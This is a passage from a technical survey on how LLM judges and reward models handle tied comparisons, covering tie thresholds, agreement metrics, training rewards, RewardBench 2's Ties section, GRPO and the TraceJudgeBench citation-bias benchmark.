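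Metrics that score in decimals almost never give two translations the same score, which puts them at a disadvantage. Tie calibration corrects for this by choosing a threshold $\epsilon$ and treating any smaller difference in scores as a tie. It tries every difference in the data as the threshold and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy. The method works for any judge that scores answers.

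| Human verdict | Judge's score for X minus score for Y | No threshold | Threshold of 1 | Threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | +0.2 | X (wrong) | Tie (right) | Tie (right) |
| X | −0.4 | Y (wrong) | Tie (wrong) | Tie (wrong) |
| Tie | +0.6 | X (wrong) | Tie (right) | Tie (right) |
| X | +1.2 | X (right) | X (right) | Tie (wrong) |
| Y | −2.5 | Y (right) | Y (right) | Y (right) |
| **Accuracy** | | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

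Calibration would select a threshold of 1 over 2. Both find all the human ties, so tie recall is 100%, but the larger threshold also marks a real difference as a tie, which lowers tie precision from 67% to 50%. In the second row, both thresholds replace the wrong winner with a false tie. Accuracy counts a wrong winner and a false tie as equally bad, although a wrong winner usually does more damage to a ranking.

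Deutsch and colleagues chose each metric's threshold on the same data they used to test it. They consider this fair for comparing metrics, since every threshold is chosen this way, but the thresholds may not suit new data. For the metric BLEURT-20, a threshold from one year's English-German data worked nearly as well on another year's. The Chinese-English threshold did not transfer, probably because human ties rose from 23% of pairs to 41%. Thresholds can also make one answer tie with two others that don't tie with each other.

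The choice of threshold for calling a tie can have little effect on how often a judge agrees with people. In *ReFigBench* (2026), models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, and a judge scores the results. The paper compares the judge's scores with 4,270 human verdicts, about 30% of which were ties. Three-way agreement was 51.2% when only identical scores counted as ties, 52.6% with a threshold of two points and 50.9% with a threshold of five.

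The two-point threshold did little harm because the judge's choices below it were no better than guesses. When the scores were less than two points apart and the person had picked a winner, the judge picked the same one only 46.7% of the time. Turning all pairs below the threshold into ties lost about 143 correct verdicts, and the small rise in agreement implies that it gained roughly 200. By that estimate, people picked a winner in about 60% of these pairs and called the other 40% ties, compared with 30% ties across all pairs.

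### Agreement without the ties

Researchers often report how well a judge agrees with people only on pairs where both picked a winner, which makes the judge look much better. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, had eight judges each compare answers from about 25,000 Chatbot Arena votes. When the judge and the voter both picked a winner, they agreed 71.9–77.5% of the time. Across all pairs, including those where either called a tie, they agreed only 43.8–48.5% of the time. Voters had called ties on about 40% of pairs, so a judge that always answered "tie" would have agreed with them almost as often.

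An example with 100 pairs shows how both figures can be true of the same judge. Suppose people pick a winner on 60 pairs and call a tie on 40. On the 60, the judge picks the same winner 36 times, picks the other answer 12 times and calls a tie 12 times. On the 40, it picks a winner 32 times and calls a tie 8 times. Its three-way agreement is 44%. Without ties, its agreement is 36 out of 48, or 75%, but this leaves out the 52 pairs where people, the judge or both called a tie, and the judge matched people on only 8 of those.

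A judge can also raise its agreement without ties by calling a tie on difficult pairs. If it did this on 10 of the 12 pairs where it had picked the wrong winner, that figure would rise to 95%, while its three-way agreement would still be 44%.

The MT-Bench study found that leaving out ties raises agreement between people too, so it is reasonable to compare a judge with people if both figures include ties or both leave them out. Judges don't all err in the same direction. The judges in Kargi and Salinas' study called ties on 13–47% of pairs, though some of those were reversals that the researchers counted as ties. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, people called ties on 23% of pairs, and five of the six judges did so more often.

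Judges can agree poorly with people on ties and still rank models similarly. The eight judges' rankings of 55 models correlated with the human ranking at 0.87–0.98. The distances between models were less accurate, with average errors of 27.5–63.4 Elo points. Kargi and Salinas reduced the error to 17.9 points by converting each score difference into a win probability, so that a narrow win counted for less than a clear one. They argue against turning narrow wins into ties, because a small but stable preference between two strong models helps rank them. Tie calibration discards that preference, so the better method depends on whether the goal is to rank models or to judge each pair.

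Judges tend to agree with each other more than they agree with people. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on a system for emotional support, compared three judges and found that any two agreed on 66–76% of verdicts with ties and 82–91% without. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared three-way verdicts on 2,430 pairs using Cohen's $\kappa$, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. $\kappa$ was 0.445 between judges and 0.128 between judges and people. So if a second judge also calls a tie, that is weak evidence that people would.

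### Pairs that people tie or disagree on

Even when most people call a tie, judges often pick a winner. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Diverging Preferences*, using two datasets that kept each annotator's verdict. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of answers, each compared by four annotators who could call ties. In HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. The table shows how often a judge with a tie option picked a winner.

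| Human verdicts | Judge picks a winner, MultiPref | Judge picks a winner, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the better answer | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly ties | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Disagreement about the better answer | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge picked no winner on 57% of the pairs that people mostly called ties, about twice the 27% rate on pairs where people agreed on a winner. On HelpSteer2, the rate was only 1.4 times as high on human ties (48% compared with 35%). The relationship may be weaker there partly because annotators used a five-point scale, so two answers can get the same score even when the annotator prefers one.

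The judge was often as decisive when people disagreed as when they agreed. Zhang and colleagues think an ideal judge would call the disputed pairs ties. That seems reasonable for a leaderboard, because a two-two split and four ties both average out to no preference. But a tie label hides the difference between strong disagreement and indifference. The disputed pairs also include three-one splits, where a judge that follows the majority could reasonably pick a winner.

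Most of the disagreements were about taste or an ambiguous request. The amount of detail contributed to 38% of the disagreements sampled from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, while errors contributed to 14% and 24%. A judge that always resolves such disagreements the same way rewards one taste over another. Manakul and colleagues' speech judges, for example, favored the longer of two answers that people had called a tie.

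The judge also consistently preferred compliance to refusal. On MultiPref pairs where one answer complied with a request, the other refused and people disagreed about which was better, the compliant answer won 68% of the time and lost 18%. Zhang and colleagues then searched WildBench, a benchmark that uses a judge, for prompts likely to divide people. Of the 50 they ranked as most divisive, 21 had produced both compliant answers and refusals, and the judge preferred the compliant answer every time. A model that refuses such requests as a matter of policy would lose points on all of them, though many people would approve of the refusals.

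Researchers can easily overrate a judge when they test it on pairs that people dispute. If two people compare each pair and a researcher keeps only the pairs on which they disagree, their agreement on those pairs is zero by construction. A judge that matches either person's choice will then seem to agree with people better than people agree with each other.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, found this effect in ratings of code summaries. On contested summaries, GPT-4-turbo seemed to outperform people at judging whether the content was adequate. When the researchers put one of the human raters in GPT-4-turbo's place and selected contested summaries using the other people's ratings, that person had a similar advantage. Across all summaries, GPT-4-turbo did worse than a person. The study used scores for single summaries, but the same selection problem would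 affect pairs.

### Reading ties from probabilities

A verdict alone doesn't show how close the judge was to choosing differently. *TrustJudge* uses the probabilities that the judge assigns to a win, a tie and a loss. It adds up each outcome's probabilities over both orders of the answers and picks the outcome with the highest total.

| Order | X wins | Tie | Y wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| X first | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
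| Y first | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| **Total** | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

The stated verdicts reverse when the answers swap order, which the common rule counts as a tie. TrustJudge picks X because the judge favored X more strongly in one order than it favored Y in the other. An optional margin, $\delta$, turns the result into a tie if the top two totals are too close. With $\delta = 0.4$, this pair would be a tie, even though "tie" has the lowest total. The margin therefore measures how weak the judge's overall preference is, not the probability it gives to a tie.

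The default margin is zero, and the method's main purpose is to break ties. When it added likelihoods over both orders of the answers, its verdicts matched the reference labels 1.2–6.9 percentage points more often than those of a baseline that counted disagreements between orders as ties. But this measure counts every tie as wrong when one answer is better, which favors a method that breaks ties. The measure also doesn't show whether the remaining ties are correct.

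*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Bridge, a method that replaces the judge's standard for a tie with people's. Bridge converts the judge's probabilities into a position on a scale from a clear win for one answer to a clear win for the other. Two cutoffs, fitted to human verdicts, mark the range where a tie is most natural.

If the two cutoffs are the same distance from the middle, the model is the Rao-Kupper model. For a pair exactly in the middle, cutoffs at ±0.2 give a 10% chance of a tie, and cutoffs at ±0.85 give a 40% chance. Moving the cutoffs farther apart could therefore correct a judge that calls too few ties without changing which answer it prefers. Bridge can also adjust for features such as length that affect judges and people differently. In tests with six judges, it improved agreement with human ratings, though it needs some human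 labels for each new use.

*BayesJudge* estimates ties and position bias together, using only stated verdicts. Each pair has a preference $\theta$ for X and a tie tendency $\tau$, and each judge has a position bias $\beta$. When X comes first, the model makes the three verdicts proportional to

$$\text{X wins: } e^{\theta+\beta}, \qquad \text{tie: } e^{\tau}, \qquad \text{Y wins: } e^{-\theta-\beta}.$$

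When X comes second, the sign of $\beta$ changes, so judging both orders separates preference from bias, as in the slot-bonus model, whatever the value of $\tau$. (The log-odds of X beating Y are $2(\theta+\beta)$ when X comes first, so $\beta$ is half the slot bonus $b$, and the estimate of −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5 corresponds to $b = -4.7$.)

The researchers also prove that forced choices can't reveal how often a judge or person would have called a tie. If X wins 60% of forced choices, the same data could come from a judge who would never call a tie or from one who would call a tie half the time, choose X 30% of the time and choose Y 20% of the time. In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons, replacing ties with random winners made the error in the estimated tie tendency about ten times as large.

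On SummEval, a benchmark of machine-written summaries, the model's uncertainty correlated at 0.40 with disagreement among people. Some of this correlation is built in, because the model uses the same people's verdicts to estimate its uncertainty. A high tie tendency can also reflect ambiguity rather than equality, so it doesn't show that two summaries are equally good.

In the same data, how well a judge matches human ties depends a lot on whose ties they are. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the summaries. The fitted model suggests that the crowdworkers called a tie when in doubt, while the experts disagreed in more varied ways. Using only human verdicts, the model correctly predicted a left-out crowdworker's verdict 68.9% of the time and a left-out expert's 43.7% of the time. Adding GPT-4o-mini's verdicts lowered the crowdworker figure to 42.3% and raised the expert figure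 to 65.3%.

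## Training judges and reward models to return ties

Most of the judges discussed so far are general-purpose models that follow a prompt. Developers also train models specifically to judge. Whether such a model learns to call ties depends on what its training rewards, which is usually naming a winner.

### When a tie pays

*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant way of training a judge. The judge reads a pair of answers, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the pair's known label and 0 otherwise. This is reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that were rewarded. The labels can include ties, but Hong and colleagues used only A and B.

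Under this scheme, the expected reward for a verdict is the probability that it matches the label. If no label is a tie, a tie verdict always earns 0, while a blind guess earns 0.5 on average. The judge therefore earns more reward by guessing, even when it cannot tell which answer is better.

Adding tie labels is of limited help because a tie is the judge's best verdict only when it is the most likely label. Suppose the judge estimates that the label for a pair is A with probability 40%, B with probability 35% and a tie with probability 25%. Its best verdict is A, even though A is only slightly more likely than B and has a 60% chance of being wrong.

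This puts a minimum on how often annotators have to call ties. If they call a tie on two equally good answers with probability $t$, and otherwise favor each answer equally often, each answer wins with probability $(1-t)/2$. A tie is the most likely label only if $t$ is above one third. Annotators who use ties sparingly might call them on only 30% of equally good pairs. A judge trained on their labels would score higher by naming a winner, even if it correctly identified the answers as equal, unless it could also predict which of these pairs the annotators would call ties.

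One remedy is to give the judge partial credit $k$ for returning a tie, whatever the label is. The judge then maximizes its expected reward by returning a tie when no other verdict has a probability above $k$. The table shows the expected reward for each verdict in the 40-35-25 example.

| Verdict | Only a match earns a reward | Tie always earns 0.3 | Tie always earns 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
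| B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Tie | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

If every label is A or B, the more likely one has a probability of at least 0.5, so the credit for a tie has to exceed 0.5 to make a difference. A penalty for wrong winners works the same way. If a correct winner scores 1, a wrong one scores $-m$ and a tie scores 0, naming a winner has a higher expected score than a tie only when the winner's probability is above $m/(1+m)$. This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3.

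Giving too much credit for ties is risky early in training. If a tie earns 0.6 and a new judge picks the right winner only 55% of the time, it can earn more by calling every pair a tie than by picking winners. It may then learn to always return ties before it learns to tell better answers from worse ones.

Another remedy is to have the judge report a probability for each verdict and to grade the report with a proper scoring rule, which is a rule under which honest probabilities get the best expected score. One example is the Brier score. If the judge reports probabilities $q_i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the actual label and 0 for the others, the penalty is

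$$\sum_i (q_i - y_i)^2.$$

In the example, reporting 40%, 35% and 25% has an expected penalty of 0.655. Reporting 100% for A raises it to 1.2, and reporting 100% for a tie raises it to 1.5. Whoever uses the judge can then decide what counts as a tie, such as any pair where A and B are within ten percentage points. The incentive to be precise is weak in close cases, though. A judge that gave each verdict a probability of one third would have an expected penalty of 0.667, only slightly worse than the honest report.

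### Rewarding consistent verdicts

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges to reason before giving a verdict. They started from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and used about 22,000 answer pairs, labeled without human annotators. For 17,000 everyday requests, a language model wrote the worse answer by responding to a distorted version of the request. For 5,000 math problems, the worse answer reached a wrong result. Every pair therefore had a better answer, and the main version of the judge could not return a tie.

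To reduce position bias, they put both orders of each pair into the same training batch. In one version, they also rewarded the judge only if it picked the better answer in both orders. A separate version scored one answer at a time from 0 to 10 and was rewarded when the better answer got the higher score. The table shows results for the 8B model on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of pairs with a verifiable correct answer.

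| Version of the 8B judge | Correct in both orders | Reversals or tied scores |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing pairs, before training | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| Trained on one random order | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Trained on both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Trained with the consistency reward | 43.9% | 28.7% |
| Scoring separately, before training | 42.9% | 25.1% |
| Scoring separately, after training | 53.8% | 9.4% |

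Showing the judge both orders made almost no difference on this benchmark, although it reduced reversals on the smaller JudgeBench from 32.9% to 27.7%. The consistency reward was more effective, but not all of the reversals it removed became correct verdicts. The share of pairs that the judge got wrong in both orders rose from at most 24% to about 27%, though it hardly changed on JudgeBench.

A consistency reward can have this effect because of how it scores guesses. Suppose the judge can't tell which answer the label favors. Under the ordinary reward, always choosing the first slot is right in one of the two orders, so it gets 0.5 on average. Picking one answer at random and sticking with it in both orders also gets 0.5 on average, so the reward favors neither habit. Under the consistency reward, always choosing the first slot gets nothing, while sticking with one answer still gets 0.5 on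 average.

The consistency reward therefore favors any tie-breaker that doesn't depend on the order of the answers, such as length or a familiar style. A judge that also used such a tie-breaker on equally good answers would consistently pick a winner when it should return a tie in both orders. Removing the labels and rewarding only agreement between the two orders wouldn't teach correct ties either, because a judge could earn the full reward by always returning a tie.

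It is unclear whether J1 acquired such a tie-breaker. The 8B judge trained on both orders improved from 54.0% to 73.4% on RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice subtle errors despite differences in style. Its training evidently didn't make it rely more on style when there was an error to find. However, none of the five benchmarks is designed to test equal pairs, which have no error to find.

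After training, the version that scored answers separately gave fewer tied scores, as expected from its reward. This was an improvement because every pair in the benchmark had a correct answer, so any tie was an error. The same reward would also have discouraged correct ties. Whitehouse and colleagues report reversals and tied scores as a single measure, where lower is better.

A lower tie rate can also come with lower accuracy. The trained 70B scorer tied on 13.7% of pairs, compared with 9.4% for the 8B scorer. But when the 70B scorer picked a winner, it was right about 75% of the time, compared with 59% for the smaller model.

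### Judges trained on tie labels

At least one judge from 2026 learns from ties. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters to answer A, B or tie. Each model first imitates good judgments, then learns to prefer judgments that ignore order, length and formatting, and finally goes through reinforcement learning. In this last stage, a verdict earns a reward of 2 if it agrees with a pair of reference scores and 0 otherwise, so when the scores are equal, only a tie is rewarded.

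Only 1.1% of the 100,000 pairs in the source data were labeled ties, and another 10.8% were labeled "both bad". The researchers excluded the "both bad" pairs and drew a sample of about 7,900, raising the share of ties to 3.9%, or roughly 300 pairs.

Sampling more ties changes when a tie is the best verdict. Suppose the source data labels a certain kind of pair A 45% of the time, B 40% and a tie 15%. If the sampling was random within each label, tied pairs were about three times as likely to be selected as the others. In the sample, the same kind of pair would be labeled A about 34% of the time, B 30% and a tie 36%. The best verdict would change from A to a tie even though the answers were the same. Developers therefore can't determine the right number of ties from the training data alone, because how often each label appears depends partly on how they sampled the data.

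Yang, Feng and colleagues report macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for each of the three verdicts and averages the three scores. Ties count for a third of the result however rare they are, so a judge that never calls a tie can't score above 66.7%. The table compares the 8B FairJudge with the model it started from and with a much larger general-purpose model. People labeled the PandaLM test set.

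| Model | Agreement, PandaLM | Macro-F1, PandaLM | Agreement, JudgeLM | Macro-F1, JudgeLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B (starting point) | 69.6% | 54.1% | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.8% | 64.6% | 79.6% | 61.9% |
| FairJudge-8B | 76.8% | 72.2% | 78.8% | 66.8% |

On PandaLM, FairJudge's macro-F1 is above 66.7%, so it must have identified some ties correctly. A rough calculation suggests that ties account for much of its improvement over the starting model. If FairJudge's F1 was about 80% on each of the two win labels, it was about 57% on ties. If the starting model's F1 was about 75% on each win label, it was only about 12% on ties. The JudgeLM results also fit this pattern. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with the labels slightly more often than FairJudge, but its macro-F1 was five points lower, which would happen if it missed more ties.

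However, FairJudge learned from ties defined as equal scores, and answers with equal scores can still differ in quality. This was true of most of the ties GPT-5 produced when it scored answers separately. A judge rewarded for reproducing score ties will also reproduce the false ones.

FairJudge was also trained to give compatible verdicts when it scores answers separately and when it compares them. The paper shows a case in which DeepSeek-V3 scored two rewritten sentences 6 and 8 but called them a tie when it saw them together. FairJudge avoids such contradictions more often than the model it started from, with a consistency of 65.5% compared with 60.6%. As with J1, consistency doesn't show which verdict was right. In the DeepSeek case, either the tie or the two-point gap could be the mistake.

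Hong and colleagues train their judge on the reasons that annotators gave for their preferences. The same model acts as both teacher and student, but only the teacher is given the reasons, and the student learns to match the teacher's predictions word by word. On several subjective categories, these judges did 2 to 9 percentage points better than judges trained only on whether the verdict matched. Written reasons could help with close pairs, because they may show that the choice came down to a minor detail. But a judge that has to answer A or B can't use that information to call a tie.

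### Ties in reward-model training

A reward model's scores usually have many decimals, so exact ties are rare. Training can, however, teach the model to give equally good answers nearly equal scores.

The standard method uses the Bradley-Terry model. For each pair, training raises the score of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, which makes the observed choice more probable under the model. The developer must discard a tied pair or label one of its answers as the winner. *TODO* gives an example from a version of UltraFeedback in which every pair has a winner. The question is what activity Ninette de Valois was professionally involved in. Both answers name ballet, describe her as a dancer and choreographer and mention that she founded the Royal Ballet, and GPT-4 gave both a score of 8.5. The dataset labels one as preferred. That answer also ends with "Confidence: 95%", so a model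 trained on the pair may learn to give higher scores to answers with such statements.

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) calculates what happens when people who would have called a tie are forced to choose and do so at random. Suppose that equal answers would tie half the time and that answer X is better than another answer by 1 in log-odds. In the Rao-Kupper model, X would win 47.5% of comparisons and 41.5% would be ties. Splitting the ties evenly gives X 68.3% of the labels, which corresponds to a gap of 0.77. A true gap of 3 shrinks to 2.54, and at this tie rate no gap shrinks by more than 0.51. The reward model therefore still ranks the answers correctly but understates the distances between them.

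The assumption of random choices matters a great deal. If annotators or judges settled every tie in favor of the longer answer, that answer would get 75% of the labels in the same example, and the reward model would learn to score it 1.1 higher than an equally good shorter one.

Liu, Ge and Zhu proposed two solutions. The first corrects the training formula for the expected shrinkage and works even when the data contain no ties. The second labels ties and trains with the Rao-Kupper model. To test the second, they had open-weight language models add tie labels to an existing dataset, and training with ties consistently beat training without them. They describe the lack of human tie labels as the study's main limitation. The result shows that a tie model suits data with labels from language models, but not that people would agree with those labels.

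Developers can also train a language model on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. The most common method is direct preference optimization (DPO). It compares the model in training with a frozen copy called the reference model, and treats an increase in an answer's probability, relative to that copy, as the answer's reward. Chen and colleagues use a formula for the ideal result. If the better of two answers wins with probability $\gamma$, then

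$$\frac{\pi(\text{better})}{\pi(\text{worse})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{better})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{worse})} \left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the trained model gives an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for the reference model, and $\beta$ controls how close the two models stay. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 1$, the trained model should favor the better answer nine times as strongly as the reference model does. For a tie, $\gamma = 0.5$ and the last factor is 1, so the ratio shouldn't change. A tied pair is therefore a reason to leave the model's preference between the two answers as it was.

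Chen and colleagues tested this on translation and summarization in 2024, using tied pairs that no person had judged equal. For each sentence, a model wrote 32 translations, and an automatic metric scored them. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries, they trained a model with ordinary DPO, then used the pair with the smallest difference in that model's implied rewards as the tie.

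Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring answer as the winner, made the trained models worse at their tasks. Performance didn't suffer this way when the researchers labeled the ties as ties and replaced the Bradley-Terry formula with the Rao-Kupper or Davidson version. The trained models also stayed closer to the reference model, as the formula predicts. So the main benefit was that developers could keep tied pairs without harm, though doing so didn't clearly improve quality over discarding them.

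*TODO*, also from 2024, reported larger benefits from a similar method. It tested two models, based on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, trained on sets of 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Between 0% and 30% of the pairs were ties, meaning that GPT-4 had given both answers the same quality score. The models predicted preferences better than those trained with DPO and scored higher on MT-Bench. The method also beat DPO on ordinary data without ties, so some of the gain must come from another part of it, which requires a clear winner to be ahead by a fixed margin. The main test of preference prediction used 1,500 pairs without ties, so it couldn't show whether the models had learned to treat equal answers equally.

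These methods haven't displaced the older approach. *IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model for research ideas with the plain Bradley-Terry formula on 19,670 pairs, each with a winner. Part of its benchmark matches papers accepted by a conference with papers it rejected. This part excludes pairs whose average review scores differed by less than 0.5, because such borderline cases add noise. That is a sensible way to get reliable labels, but it leaves the benchmark with few comparisons in which a tie might be right.

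### Scoring several correct answers

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of how reward models treat equally good answers. Its Ties section has 102 questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", that have many correct answers. A good reward model should score every correct color above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one correct color to another.

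The score combines two conditions. The lowest-scoring correct answer must beat the highest-scoring wrong one, and the margin between them must be larger than the spread among the correct answers. Suppose a reward model gives the correct answers "red" and "green" 5.0 and 4.2, and the wrong answer "brown" 3.9. Both correct answers beat brown, so the model meets the first condition. But it fails the second, because the spread between the correct answers is 0.8 and the margin over brown is only 0.3. If green had scored 4.8, the spread would have been 0.2 and the margin 0.9, and the model would have met both conditions.

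The second condition matters when developers use the scores for training. With the original scores, changing the answer from "brown" to "green" raises the reward by 0.3, while changing it from "green" to "red" raises it by 0.8. Training on these rewards pushes a model more strongly toward always answering "red" than toward avoiding wrong answers.

The table shows some of the published results, with the average over all six sections of the benchmark for comparison.

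| Model | Ties score | Overall average |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (Llama 3.1 70B) | 90.6 | 80.5 |
| PGRM | 88.9 | 80.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.2 | 75.4 |

Skywork-Reward-V2 had the best overall average but scored nine points below LMUnit on ties, so a model that is good at picking the best answer may not treat equally good answers evenly. These results date from 2025, and newer judges may do better. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* entry, which covers 188 systems, still lists the benchmark as a whole as unsaturated, meaning systems can still improve on it.

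Training data can make a large difference to how well a reward model handles ties. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two collections of preferences, separately and together. Starting from Qwen 2.5 7B, the best models scored 62.4 and 56.0 on ties with one collection each, and 87.6 with both. The effect was much smaller for some other starting models. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model, also mattered. At moderate rates, a second and third pass through the data raised the ties score, from 51.7 to 58.2 in one case, but at the highest rate, repeated passes lowered it from 40.3 to 31.1. The improvements didn't require tie labels, since every training pair had a winner.

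The test doesn't measure whether a judge calls a tie when it compares two answers. Some questions come with 20 or more answers, so judges that write out their verdicts have to score each answer separately, according to a copy of the benchmark's documentation on Ecosyste.ms. Coarse scores help here, because a judge that gives every correct color a 10 and every wrong one a 1 has no spread among the correct answers. The questions are also simple, with answers that are plainly right or wrong, and it is easier to recognize two colors of the rainbow as equally good answers than two ways of cleaning a showerhead.

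### Why developers avoid ties

Benchmarks rarely reward a tie. *IdeaReward*'s benchmark gives half credit when a judge scores both ideas in a pair equally, which is what guessing would earn on average. Outside its Ties section, RewardBench 2 gives 0.5 to a judge that gives the correct answer and one of three wrong answers the same top score, and 0.25 for a four-way tie. These rules are fair when every question has a best answer, but they give developers no reason to train a judge to call ties. Malik and colleagues found that the Ties score was less closely related than most other section scores to how well a reward model selected answers on tests such as math and coding. They point out that those tests don't require the skill that the Ties section measures.

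Developers have also preferred pairs with a clear winner because such pairs make better training data. According to Chen and colleagues, Llama 3's developers discarded pairs of similar answers, and Qwen2's developers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring of several answers.

In reinforcement learning, tied rewards have a more direct cost. Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model writes several answers to the same question and a judge or reward model scores them. Training then makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely. The strength of the push on answer $j$ is its advantage,

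$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where $r_j$ is its reward, and $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all the answers get the same reward, every $r_j - \bar{r}$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The developer has still paid for generating and judging the answers.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this problem by the share of answer pairs in a group that have identical rewards and by the share of groups in which all the rewards are identical. The paper treats lower values of both as better. In its example, six of eight answers get 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, so 15 of the 28 pairs (54%) are tied. The group is still useful, because the advantages are about +0.5 for the six best answers, −0.3 for the next and −2.6 for the worst. A high rate of tied pairs is therefore much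 less harmful than a high rate of tied groups.

In one experiment, a judge scored answers to medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria, either marking each criterion true or false or rating it from 0 to 10. The ratings produced fewer tied pairs in all eight training setups and fewer tied groups in seven. Models trained on the ratings also did better in 10 of 16 comparisons. These included seven of the eight with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, though most of those gains were small, and only three of the eight with the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B.

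The ratings did not become more accurate, and with GPT-OSS-20B their accuracy fell in all four settings where the researchers measured it. The trained models usually improved anyway, so breaking ties can evidently help training even when individual judgments get slightly worse. This is probably because many of the ties came from the coarse true-or-false scale and hid real differences, which the stronger judge could detect on a finer scale. The weaker judge's extra distinctions may have been mostly noise.

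The tie rate can't distinguish these cases. A judge that added a tiny random number to every score would have a tie rate of zero but wouldn't judge any better. When eight answers are equally good, they should get identical rewards, and the model should learn nothing from comparing them.

False winners can do more harm than the score difference suggests, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose seven equally good answers get 0.80 and an eighth gets 0.81 because it is slightly longer. The eighth answer's advantage is about 2.6, the same as if it were the only right answer and had scored 1 while the others scored 0. Some variants, such as Dr. GRPO, leave out the division, so small score differences produce small advantages.

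Developers could keep a fine scoring scale and treat score differences smaller than the judge's run-to-run variation as ties. That would remove many arbitrary winners while keeping the larger distinctions. It wouldn't remove a steady preference for longer answers if the preference is larger than that variation.

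## Checking whether a judge's ties are correct

If a judge calls more ties after its prompt changes, it may have become better at recognizing equal answers or worse at telling answers apart. The tie rate alone can't show which. Researchers have to test the judge on both equal and unequal pairs and count its ties on each. Zhao and colleagues built the benchmark TraceJudgeBench for this purpose. They found that instructions meant to remove a bias can make a judge miss real differences.

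### The pairs in TraceJudgeBench

The benchmark tests how judges respond to citation-like formatting, such as source titles, bracketed markers and quoted snippets. Most of its questions come from HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, or FinQA, which requires calculations from financial data. Each pair has a plain answer and a "cited" one.

The 400 equal pairs are the copies described earlier, with added source labels. One question asks whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. Both answers say yes based on the same evidence, and the cited answer repeats that evidence in a block at the end.

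In the 100 moderate-gap pairs from HotpotQA, only the cited answer has a missing or weakened step. For example, both answers to a question about where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled are Coahuila, Mexico. The plain answer includes evidence about the Mascogos and about their link to the Black Seminoles, while the cited answer leaves out the link. In another 50 moderate-gap pairs, from FinQA, the cited answer leaves out part of the arithmetic, such as the number to divide by.

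In the 100 soft-gap pairs, both answers have the same conclusion and main evidence, but the plain answer is slightly more specific. The 150 correctness-conflict pairs each contain a right answer and a wrong one. The wrong answer usually has the citations, and a reversed version gives them to the right answer instead.

Two graduate students compared the HotpotQA soft-gap and moderate-gap pairs without knowing which answer the researchers expected to win. They agreed on every moderate-gap pair and called only nine of them ties. Of the soft-gap pairs, both students preferred the plain answer on only one, and at least one student called a tie on 96. The soft-gap pairs are therefore near ties by human standards, although the researchers wrote one answer to be better.

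The plain prompt asked which answer was better overall and allowed a tie. On the equal HotpotQA pairs, the cited answer won 85.8% of the time with GPT-5.5 as the judge, 50.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 47.2% with DeepSeek V4-Flash. The plain answer almost never won, so nearly all the remaining verdicts were ties.

Length doesn't explain this preference. When the researchers added filler instead of citations, all three judges chose the shorter, plain answer at least 92% of the time. Answers with only source titles added won 58.8% of comparisons judged by GPT-5.5, but only 9.5% of those judged by DeepSeek. Xu and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o-mini marked down obvious filler but preferred authoritative-sounding elaboration in every pair they tested.

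### False ties from instructions against bias

The usual remedy is to tell the judge to disregard the formatting. Zhao and colleagues tried five prompts of increasing strictness:

- The plain prompt only asks for the better answer.
- The warning adds that an answer shouldn't win merely because it looks cited.
- The ignore-citations prompt tells the judge to disregard citations, length and polish unless they change the substance.
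- The correctness-first prompt makes correctness the main test and allows completeness of support to break a tie.
- The strict prompt requires a tie whenever both answers reach the same correct conclusion, even if one has better reasoning.

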